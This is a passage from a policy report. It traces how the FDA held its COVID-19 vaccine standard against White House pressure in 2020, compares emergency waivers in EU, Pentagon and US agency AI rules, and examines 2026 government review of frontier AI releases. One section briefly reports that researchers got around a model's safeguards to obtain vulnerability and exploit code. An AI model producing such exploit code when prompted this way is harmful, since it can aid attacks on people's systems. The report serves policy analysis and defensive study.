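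On 23 September Meadows reportedly phoned Hahn to say that the White House would not sign off on the guidance because it would delay a vaccine. That evening Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House "may or may not" approve it. Officials told the Associated Press (2020) that the standard could unreasonably delay vaccines. The administration also claimed that the FDA had no clinical or medical reason for the standard. That was wrong, because Marks had a specific one, though it was debatable whether it justified the wait.

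By 29 September Marks was losing patience. He wrote to Hahn that the uncertainty was causing more problems than a decision either way, and suggested settling by the end of the day whether the guidance would be issued. He also sent a colleague a draft appendix for the briefing papers of the FDA's vaccine advisory committee, a panel of outside experts due to meet in October. FDA staff used the appendix to summarize the advice they had already given companies, including the two-month median in the same words as the blocked guidance.

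The FDA posted those papers on the morning of 6 October, with five pages of advice to vaccine makers, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Hahn told the White House they were coming but did not ask for permission. Parasidis and colleagues note that the FDA was using a federal advisory committee law that requires this kind of openness. Later that day Meadows phoned to say the White House had cleared the guidance, and the FDA published it. Trump called it "another political hit job".

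Two administration officials told reporters that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). Hahn's testimony, Marks's emails and the President's remarks make their account hard to believe.

### The results and the pressure of 11 December

The advisory committee met in public on 22 October, before any company had applied for an EUA. Marion Gruber, who ran the FDA's vaccine office, worried that an EUA would disrupt ongoing trials, including those of later vaccines, and raised expanded access as a possible alternative. One committee member urged the FDA not to grant an EUA for any COVID-19 vaccine.

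In November, Pfizer reported that its vaccine had reduced COVID-19 cases by 95 percent, and Moderna reported a reduction of 94.5 percent. A 95 percent reduction means one case in the vaccinated group for every 20 in a placebo group of the same size. Each company had counted fewer than 200 cases in total, so fewer than a dozen would have been in vaccinated people. Chance could not plausibly produce such an uneven split, so these counts were enough to show that the vaccines worked. But there were too few cases to measure the effect precisely in smaller groups, such as older people with particular illnesses. The companies also did not know how long protection lasted or whether vaccinated people could still spread the virus.

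Pfizer applied on 20 November. On 10 December the committee voted 17 to 4 for authorization. Some members were uneasy about including 16- and 17-year-olds, because only 153 had taken part in the trial. That evening Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to go ahead.

The next morning Trump called the FDA "a big, old, slow turtle" on Twitter and told Hahn to get the vaccines out. Meadows texted Hahn three times asking him to call. The press reported that Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorize the vaccine by the end of the day. But Hahn told the subcommittee only that Meadows had made a "truncated statement" that might have concerned Hahn's job, and had hung up when Hahn asked him to clarify. The FDA issued the EUA that day.

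The threat, if it was one, came after the decision, and the FDA reportedly hurried its last steps. The agency denied that pressure had affected its analysis or its timing, but the denial about timing is much harder to accept than the one about analysis.

A week later, after another committee meeting, the FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine. Both companies then wanted to offer their vaccines to trial participants who had received a placebo. Many experts objected, because once the placebo group was vaccinated, researchers could no longer compare the two groups for long-term side effects. Others thought it unethical to keep a working vaccine from volunteers. Gruber's worry had been justified, but the trials had already shown that the vaccines worked. The FDA had widened access to plasma, by contrast, before any trial had shown whether it worked.

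### What helped the standard hold

The table sets the vaccine decision beside the two earlier ones.

| | Hydroxychloroquine, March 2020 | Plasma, August 2020 | Vaccines, autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence terms given in advance | None | None | Given to companies in summer, published in October |
| Public advisory committee | No | No | Yes |
| Who requested the EUA | BARDA, on instructions | HHS | The manufacturers |
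| Career scientists | Advised waiting, then proposed a narrow EUA to avoid a looser programme | FDA scientists in favour, NIH leaders against | FDA vaccine scientists behind the terms |
| Public demand | Many patients already wanted it | Many patients already wanted it | Many people were unsure about taking it |

The early notice probably mattered most. Companies had built their trials around the two-month requirement by the time the White House objected, so withholding the document changed little in practice. The notice also gave the FDA a fixed position to defend. In March and August, officials had no published threshold and had to argue about how much evidence was enough while the President waited for an answer.

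The advisory committee gave the FDA a lawful way to publish the stricter standard without White House approval. It also let outsiders examine the data in public before the decision, which nobody outside government had been able to do with hydroxychloroquine.

The companies had their own reasons not to rush. In September nine of them jointly pledged to apply only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They did not promise to wait two months, and the White House cited industry objections when it held up the guidance. Still, Scott Gottlieb, the former commissioner, predicted that companies would follow the FDA's terms because they needed the agency's public endorsement. Political leaders could not easily bypass the companies, which ran the trials and held the data, whereas the government had been able to write the requests for the two earlier treatments itself.

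There is less evidence that career scientists were united, and it consists largely of Marks's emails and Gruber's remarks. But the subcommittee quotes no FDA scientist who wanted a shorter wait, and Gruber was more cautious than the guidance. For plasma, by contrast, the White House could side with the FDA's own scientists against NIH.

Interference was also politically riskier. A patient desperate for hydroxychloroquine might not care why the FDA had authorized it, but a vaccination campaign fails if healthy people stay away. Hahn's false claim about plasma in August had already damaged trust in the agency, and he could warn the White House that any visible change to the guidance would damage it further.

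Luck also helped the FDA keep its standard. No company had phase 3 results before the election, so the White House had no striking figure to use in pressing the FDA in October. When the results came, they were excellent, so the FDA never had to hold a mediocre vaccine with a powerful sponsor to that standard.

### Did the caution cost lives?

Waiting for evidence also leads to deaths, though nobody can identify which people died because of the delay. People who caught COVID-19 in November and died in December might have lived if they had been vaccinated earlier. The vaccines turned out to be about as safe and effective as the trials had indicated, so critics can argue in hindsight that the extra weeks provided little beyond reassurance.

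Britain's regulator authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, before the FDA did. Anthony Fauci said the British had "really rushed through that approval", then apologized. The European Medicines Agency also criticized the decision as hasty. British leaders answered that their review had been adequate, and the FDA authorized the same vaccine on 11 December.

The FDA spent those nine days on its review and the public committee meeting. The two-month rule did not cause this delay, because Pfizer had already collected the follow-up data when it applied on 20 November. The rule probably added less than three weeks, since Pfizer did not have its efficacy results until November. Saving more time would have required authorizing vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. The "may be effective" test might have allowed that, but several other COVID-19 vaccines looked promising early on and then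 did poorly in trials.

An invented example shows how to weigh speed against trust. Suppose three million people at high risk are waiting for doses that are already in the warehouse, one in 10,000 of them dies of COVID-19 each week, and the vaccine prevents 95 percent of those deaths. Authorizing it a week earlier saves 285 lives. But if the hurried decision also frightens 300,000 of those people into waiting ten more weeks, their delay leads to 285 more deaths, which cancels the gain. With real figures, either effect could be larger. If factories have made few doses, an earlier authorization saves fewer people, and if the public barely notices the haste, it does little harm to trust.

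Public trust was fragile. In a Gallup poll cited by Parasidis and colleagues, 50 percent of Americans said they were willing to take an FDA-authorized vaccine in September 2020, rising to 58 percent by November. The FDA's firmness may have helped, but much else happened in those weeks, and Parasidis and colleagues think the public dispute over the guidance may have made people more hesitant.

The British rollout also had a small benefit for Americans. On its first day, two health workers with a history of allergies had severe reactions. The FDA had the reports before it decided and put an allergy warning in its authorization. A longer follow-up in the trial would not have found these reactions, because they usually come within minutes.

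The two-month wait was defensible for a product meant for almost every healthy adult. The three weeks between Pfizer's application and the authorization are more open to criticism, because the virus was spreading fast and the trial had already produced a clear result. The FDA might have kept the public meeting but held it sooner.

### Reforms proposed afterwards

Hahn told the subcommittee that the government should seriously consider making the FDA independent of HHS, because he was concerned that others could reverse the agency's scientific decisions. Independence would have removed Azar's power to overrule him. It would have protected him less from Meadows and Trump, who pressed him directly, unless Congress had also made it harder for a president to dismiss the commissioner.

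Parasidis and colleagues proposed that the FDA require more rigorous trials before granting EUAs, attach follow-up studies to every authorization and re-examine each one at fixed intervals. The agency could do most of this under existing law. Fixed review dates might have forced an earlier decision on plasma after the RECOVERY trial. They also wanted Congress to write a stricter test for vaccine EUAs into the statute, so that a future FDA could not accept less. But a stricter legal test could also block a useful product in an emergency where large trials are impossible, such as an anthrax attack.

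The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Scientific Integrity* (2022) that the FDA, NIH, CDC and the HHS preparedness office had no procedures defining political interference or explaining how to report it. None of the four had recorded a formal internal complaint of interference between 2010 and 2021. That record is poor evidence that none occurred, because employees at the FDA, NIH and CDC told the auditors they had seen what they considered interference. Some had kept quiet because they feared retaliation, did not know how to report it, or assumed their leaders already knew.

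GAO made seven recommendations, and HHS accepted them. In December 2023, the FDA issued a policy with a definition and a reporting procedure. Training has gone more slowly. HHS launched an optional course in January 2025, and only 120 FDA employees had taken it by March.

The *Scientific Integrity Policy of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, which dates from September 2024, prohibits political interference and binds political appointees as well as career staff. One of its examples of improper influence is delaying a scientific product for reasons other than technical merit. If the policy had existed in 2020, it might have given FDA staff grounds to complain about Azar's aides. It would not have covered Meadows or Peter Navarro, the trade adviser who campaigned for hydroxychloroquine, because neither worked for the department.

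### What had changed by late 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed the "Restoring Gold Standard Science" executive order. According to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025), he revoked scientific integrity policies from the Biden years, told agencies to return to those in force at the end of his first term, and put a "senior appointee" in each agency in charge of enforcement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) describes the aim as ending the political misuse of science. In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, Barbati-Dajches (2026), writing for an advocacy group of scientists, argues that the order has weakened protections across the government. Enforcement by an appointee is a particular weakness because an employee might have to report political pressure to a political official.

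NIH withdrew its scientific integrity policy, objecting to its language on diversity and inclusion, according to Scientific American's *Trump Administration Cancels NIH Scientific Integrity Policy*. HHS kept its department-wide policy but revised it. The HHS website described the policy as prohibiting "political interference" in June 2025 and "interference" by April 2026. A general ban can still cover political interference, so the new wording does not prove that staff lost protection. HHS (2026) reported in September that the year's revisions had added principles such as registering study plans in advance and publishing negative results. These are good research practices, but they would not have helped Hahn in September 2020. The FDA has also issued a staff guide that includes a way to report concerns, according to HHS's *Implementing Gold Standard Science* (2025).

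The larger proposals have made little headway. The FDA is still part of HHS. Section 564 still applies the same "may be effective" test to drugs and vaccines, and requires only "periodic" review. The law therefore does not require the stricter vaccine standard that FDA leaders chose in 2020, and their successors can choose a different one. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, published a commentary criticizing the FDA's new leaders for overriding key scientists on COVID-19 vaccine recommendations without a well-documented explanation.

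## Emergency exceptions in existing AI rules

The European Union and the United States already allow exceptions to their AI rules. EU authorities can allow a high-risk AI system into use before its required assessment is finished. The US Defense Department can skip its senior review of an autonomous weapon, and civilian US agencies can waive safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. All three clauses leave a lot to officials' judgment, as section 564 does with EUAs. Some waive only the check that a system meets a standard, while others waive the standard itself.

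### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. One annex lists sensitive uses, including policing, hiring, border control and ambulance dispatch. Another covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices. Before its release, a high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

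Under Article 46 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority (the regulator that enforces product rules) can allow a specific system into use in its own country before the assessment is complete. This requires a justified request and exceptional reasons concerning public security, human life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. Article 46 sets no maximum number of days, but the assessment must be finished "without undue delay".

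The exception waives only the procedure. The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. On paper, this is much stricter than the EUA's "may be effective" test.

In exceptional cases, Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a regulator authorize a high-risk AI system before its conformity assessment is finished, but only if the regulator concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 46 doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so a regulator under pressure could rely on a quick reading of the company's own documents.

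The ordinary procedure is often weaker than its name suggests. For most of the listed uses, the company checks its own system with no outside body involved, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an independent assessor unless the company has fully applied recognized technical standards. When such a system is for the police or immigration authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the outside assessor.

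The emergency route in Article 46 of the EU AI Act can be more demanding than the normal one. Most high-risk systems can ordinarily go on sale without a public official judging whether they comply, but an official must make that judgment before granting an emergency exception. A company in a hurry might find it easier to finish its own check than to ask for an exception. The exception is more useful for biometric systems that need an outside assessor.

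### Police use before permission

Law enforcement and civil protection authorities can start using a high-risk system without prior permission in an urgent situation if there are exceptional reasons of public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission during or after the use, without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

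This comes much closer to waiving the standard itself. The requirements still formally apply, but police can use a system before any regulator has considered whether it meets them. Discarding the results also can't undo a raid or arrest that officers made because of them.

The regulator's independence is therefore important. According to the Council of the European Union, the market surveillance authority for police AI is either the data protection authority or another body designated under set conditions. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent of government, so they are better placed to refuse a minister than an FDA commissioner is to refuse the president.

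### Who can object, and when the rules apply

A regulator that grants permission must inform the European Commission and the other member states, though it can leave out sensitive details of police operations. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the permission counts as justified. If another member state objects, or the Commission thinks the permission is unlawful or the finding of compliance is unfounded, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved. If the Commission then decides that the permission is unjustified, the regulator must withdraw it.

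American law has no equivalent check on an EUA. But Article 46 of the EU AI Act leaves the permission in force during a dispute, gives the people affected no right to object, and does not require anyone to publish the decision. For AI in medical devices and some other regulated products, only the exceptions in those products' own laws apply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the text of Article 46 unchanged but made it less clear who decides on exceptions. It gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. The AI Office has a market surveillance authority's powers over those systems, so it would presumably handle requests for exceptions. But Article 46 still refers to permission within one country, and the Commission would rule on objections to its own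 office's decision.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk requirements for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For safety components in regulated products, the requirements now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but there is almost nothing for it to waive yet, so authorities can hardly have used it.

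The postponement relaxed the rules far more than Article 46 could have. It gave every company with a listed high-risk use another 16 months, and came into force six days before the original deadline. The reason was late technical standards and unprepared national authorities, not an emergency. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU had to pass it as legislation, so it was at least more visible than a regulator's decision about one system.

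### The Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) is an internal policy on weapons that use autonomy. Its senior review applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The department issued the current edition in January 2023 to replace one from 2012, and was still publishing it in May 2025.

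Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military puts it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

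Before approving a weapon for use, officials must verify that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that staff can reprogram it quickly if it behaves unexpectedly, and that a legal review is complete.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of these four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require written reasons or a report to anyone. The official who requests the waiver would otherwise have helped review the weapon.

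The waiver covers only the senior review. The military service developing the weapon must still test it rigorously and realistically, and its lawyers must still check that it complies with the law of war. For major programmes, the Pentagon's director of operational testing must also approve the plans for operational tests. But the directive sets no minimum number of trials and no pass mark, so without the senior review the service has more freedom to decide that its own testing was good enough.

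Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". That is a fair criticism of the directive's oversight, but the waiver does not permit the military to use an untested weapon.

Many weapons never need a waiver because the senior review does not apply to them:

- weapons that attack only targets a human operator has selected;
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, by destroying incoming missiles and other equipment;
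- operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- non-lethal weapons that use no physical force, such as some jammers, against equipment.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons at all.

### Has anyone used the waiver?

In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet pointed out that this could mean either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the department had waived the review for any that did.

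*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a third explanation: the review is so demanding that no part of the department had tried to pass it. This is plausible, since a programme can avoid the review by keeping a human operator in charge of choosing targets. But if developers avoid the review because it is difficult, they have more reason to want a waiver when a war makes an autonomous weapon urgent.

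None of these accounts identifies a waiver, and all are more than three years old. The directive requires no public notice, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none was granted.

ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes a congressional provision that would require the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice would give the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last, and part of it could be in a classified annex. If enacted, the provision would give Congress, though not the public, a way to question a waiver, and the Pentagon could not remove the notice requirement by rewriting its own directive.

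### Waivers for federal agencies' AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, gives federal agencies instructions about their own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House, issued the memorandum on 3 April 2025 to replace one from the Biden administration.

The strictest rules in M-25-21 cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Examples include deciding who qualifies for benefits, identifying criminal suspects and diagnosing patients. Agencies had a year to put seven minimum practices in place:

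- testing before deployment;
- a written assessment of the system's likely impact;
- continued monitoring;
- training for operators;
- human oversight;
- a way for affected people to get a human review or appeal, where appropriate;
- a way for users and the public to give feedback.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must first assess the risks of that system in its setting, then decide in writing that following the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

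The first ground is sensible, because switching off a working safety system until its paperwork is complete could endanger people. The second is much looser, because it does not require an emergency. It also does not require the officer to find that the system's benefits outweigh its risks, as the FDA must before it grants an EUA.

The waiver has no end date. The chief AI officer must certify each year that it is still valid and reassess it if conditions change significantly, and may revoke it at any time. The officer cannot delegate the decision to someone more junior. But the memorandum makes chief AI officers responsible for promoting the use of AI in their agencies, so the person deciding whether to waive a safeguard also has a professional interest in getting the system into use.

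Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB. The memorandum does not require OMB to approve the waiver. OMB might still notice an agency that grants waivers carelessly. But much of the pressure on the FDA in 2020 came from the White House, and OMB would be a poor safeguard against that kind of pressure because it is part of the White House.

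The agency must also publish a summary and justification of each waiver, as far as the law and government policy allow, or state publicly that it has no waivers. Of the exceptions covered here, this one comes closest to the FDA's duty to publish its reasons for an EUA. Anyone looking for actual waivers can start with these disclosures. But memorandum M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system would find it hard to use it to challenge a waiver in court.

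### Avoiding the safeguards without a waiver

An agency can also call its project a pilot, which is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. It must keep a central record of its pilots, but the duties to report waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them do not apply to pilots.

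The rules give no number for "limited", and emergency programmes can far outgrow their plans, as the Mayo Clinic's plasma programme did. An agency could likewise start a pilot in one city and extend it until it had become ordinary use. The agency would then need to follow the practices or get a waiver, but the chief AI officer would judge when the pilot had reached that point.

An official can also document that a use the memorandum presumes to be high-impact is not, and the agency must publish a summary of that decision too. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, so a military or intelligence emergency might not require a waiver.

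### The clauses compared

The table adds the EUA for comparison and separates the two routes under Article 46.

| Exception | Trigger | Who decides | What it waives | What stays binding | Time limit | Reporting duty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUA | Emergency declaration by the health secretary | FDA | Substantial evidence that the product works | "May be effective" test; benefits must outweigh risks | None fixed; ends with the declaration or when revoked | Public notice with reasons | Consultation with other health agencies; very little court review |
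| EU Article 46, main route | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life | Market surveillance authority | Finishing the assessment before release | All requirements for high-risk systems | Limited period, no maximum | To the Commission and member states | Objections within 15 days; the Commission can have permission withdrawn |
| EU Article 46, police and civil protection | Urgent public security reasons or imminent danger to people | The police or civil protection authority at first, then the regulator | Permission before use | The same requirements, unchecked at first | Must request permission without undue delay | As above, except for sensitive police data | The regulator can stop the use |
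| Directive 3000.09 | "Urgent military need" | Deputy secretary of defense | Senior review before development and use | Testing and legal review | None | None in the directive | None in the directive |
| M-25-21 | More risk from complying, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | The agency's chief AI officer | One or more safeguards for high-impact AI | Safeguards not waived; other laws | None; yearly certification | To OMB within 30 days; public summary | No outside approval |

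Article 46 is the only one of these exceptions that requires someone to finish the ordinary approval process. Such a requirement would have made a considerable difference to plasma, whose EUA did not require anyone to run a trial. The military waiver keeps the duty to test but removes senior officials' review of the results. Under M-25-21, an agency can waive both testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, so it might use a system for years without learning how well it works.

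The American AI rules are also easier to rewrite than section 564 or the EU AI Act, which can be changed only by legislation. A deputy secretary of defense approved Directive 3000.09, and whoever holds that office grants its waivers. OMB can replace its memorandum, as it replaced the previous one.

### An invented crisis under all three

In this invented example, explosive drones have hit several cities, and people calling for help cannot get through. A company offers AI software that ranks emergency calls and decides where to send ambulances. It has also built a version that steers armed drones to find and attack the crews launching the explosive drones. Nobody outside the company has tested either product, and officials want both running within 48 hours.

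Suppose the European part happens in 2028, when the high-risk requirements apply to emergency dispatch. The attacks are an imminent threat to life, so a civil protection authority could start using the call-ranking software immediately and request permission afterwards. To grant permission, the regulator would have to conclude that an untested system was accurate and robust enough to comply. It should refuse, and the authority would then have to switch the software off. But Article 46 gives the regulator no deadline, so by then the software might have been sending ambulances to the wrong places for weeks.

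If a US federal disaster agency wanted the same software to rank requests for help, its chief AI officer could write a risk assessment, find that testing would be an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, and waive the testing the same day. The officer would have to coordinate with colleagues but not get outside approval, and OMB might not hear about the waiver for a month. A careful officer would keep human oversight and monitoring in place, since neither has to delay the launch much. Certifying a pilot in one city would be just as fast and involve less reporting.

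Whether the military needs a waiver depends on what the armed drones attack. If they only shot down incoming drones to defend a base, and an operator could intervene, they would not need senior review. If they hunted for launch crews, they would be attacking people, so they would need senior approval before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary could waive both reviews within hours.

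The service would still have to test the weapon rigorously and realistically, which it could not credibly do in two days, so following the directive would mean missing the deadline. If the service instead called two days of trials rigorous, the senior officials best placed to object would no longer be reviewing the weapon.

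## Frontier AI models: whether release approvals could be relaxed as the FDA's were

No US law requires a company to get permission before releasing a frontier AI model, meaning a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at the time. Companies set their own safety standards and release dates. Yet in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. It has since written rules for reviewing new models but will not publish them. An emergency exception like the EUA is a departure from an ordinary standard. American AI review has no public standard, so officials could relax it more easily than drug approval, and outsiders might never notice.

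### Companies' own release standards

OpenAI decides on releases under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ranks how dangerous a model's abilities are in fields such as hacking and biology. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides.

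OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* gives an example from June 2026, in which the company tested its new flagship model on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete a working attack on its own. OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the Critical level for hacking, but added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

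The 2025 framework also has an exception that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025, on the reasoning that the company would add little to a danger someone else had already created.

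That reasoning is sound for a single decision, because a second company protects few people by withholding a capability that criminals can already get from another. But suppose three companies each block 99 percent of dangerous requests, and one then releases a model that blocks only 80 percent. The other two could drop to 85 percent and still be stricter than their rival, and the clause sets no date for going back to 99 percent.

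The clause works like an emergency exception, but no public official has to declare an emergency. A competitor's release triggers it, and the company that would profit from looser rules decides whether the conditions are met. The duty to announce the change is the best protection, because outsiders would at least learn that the company had lowered its standard. A company can also rewrite its whole policy at any time.

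### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

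An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Before that draft, some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". The order, however, states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Just Security argued that the President could not lawfully have created a permit system anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

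The NSA's threshold only determines which models officials examine. The order sets no standard that an examined model must meet, so even a company that knew the threshold would not know what its model needed to pass.

Officials finished the framework in August and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. A closed model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on servers its developer controls. Various administration officials share the review, and no single office is in charge.

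In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold back models from British testers because it wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). In early November, the administration refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

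### Two models withdrawn and a third delayed

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, access to both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

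The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including one from a competitor, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models it tested, which makes its claim easier to check than the government's unexplained letter.

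The Commerce Department used export law, which Congress did not design for judging whether an AI model is safe. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, describes a rule that lets the department tell a company by confidential letter that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. According to the essay, this probably doesn't cover people who merely use Fable, because they receive answers but never see the weights. The government might reply that rivals can train their own models on enough of those answers. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it applied the ban to foreigners from all countries.

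Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some US organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable became available to the public again the next day.

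Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI began the release on 26 June with about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

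After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to everyone two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

The official was right about the order, which requires no permission. But OpenAI agreed to the limits within two weeks of the government taking a competitor's models off the market. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a progressive think tank, treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every later developer. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a right-leaning think tank, also concluded that the supposedly voluntary programme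 was really an involuntary system of preapproval. OpenAI gave a milder reason, saying that cooperating was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. Both explanations could be true. As of late 2026, companies approve their own releases, but a company that ignored a White House request would be taking a large risk.

### Relaxing an unwritten standard

An EUA requires a public declaration and published reasons. In 2020, these let journalists, doctors and members of Congress see that the government had made an exception, though they did not prevent bad decisions.

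Relaxing the review of AI models would require neither. Officials could end a 30-day review after three days, accept the company's own test results, decide that a model falls below the classified threshold, or not ask for access at all. To outsiders, each would look like an ordinary release. The order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a person harmed by a careless review could not sue under it.

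Officials can tighten the review as freely as they can relax it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June withdrawal "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for what is too dangerous. It added that the government's poor relations with Anthropic made the motive hard to judge.

The known pressure in 2026 has mostly been to restrict models, the reverse of 2020. There is no public evidence that officials have allowed the release of a model they thought was dangerous. But the discretion used to restrict models could also be used to release them, and very few written rules would stop a president who wanted a model released before an election or during a war.

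### Proposals to require approval

Under approval regulation, a company may not release a product until a regulator finds that it meets a set standard. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether this could work for frontier AI. They define it as a government licence that depends on a required minimum of experiments, and they found several places where a simple copy of the FDA would fit badly:

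- The product is hard to define. A pill stays the same after approval, but developers keep adjusting a model, and other companies build new products on top of it.
- Regulators often cannot put a probability on the harms, or even list them all.
- The harms can spread. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, while a model can help someone attack people who have never used it.
- Many different actors take part in building and deploying a model, so it is unclear who should apply for the licence and answer for the results.

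Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of approval. They thought better testing methods and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

Later writers often suggest that the computing power used in training should trigger a review, because regulators can measure it in advance. Tech Policy Press accepts this only as a first screen, since cheap adjustments after training can change what a model can do. It would add tests for dangerous abilities, checks for later changes, incident reports and an analysis of how the company releases the model, including whether it publishes the weights.

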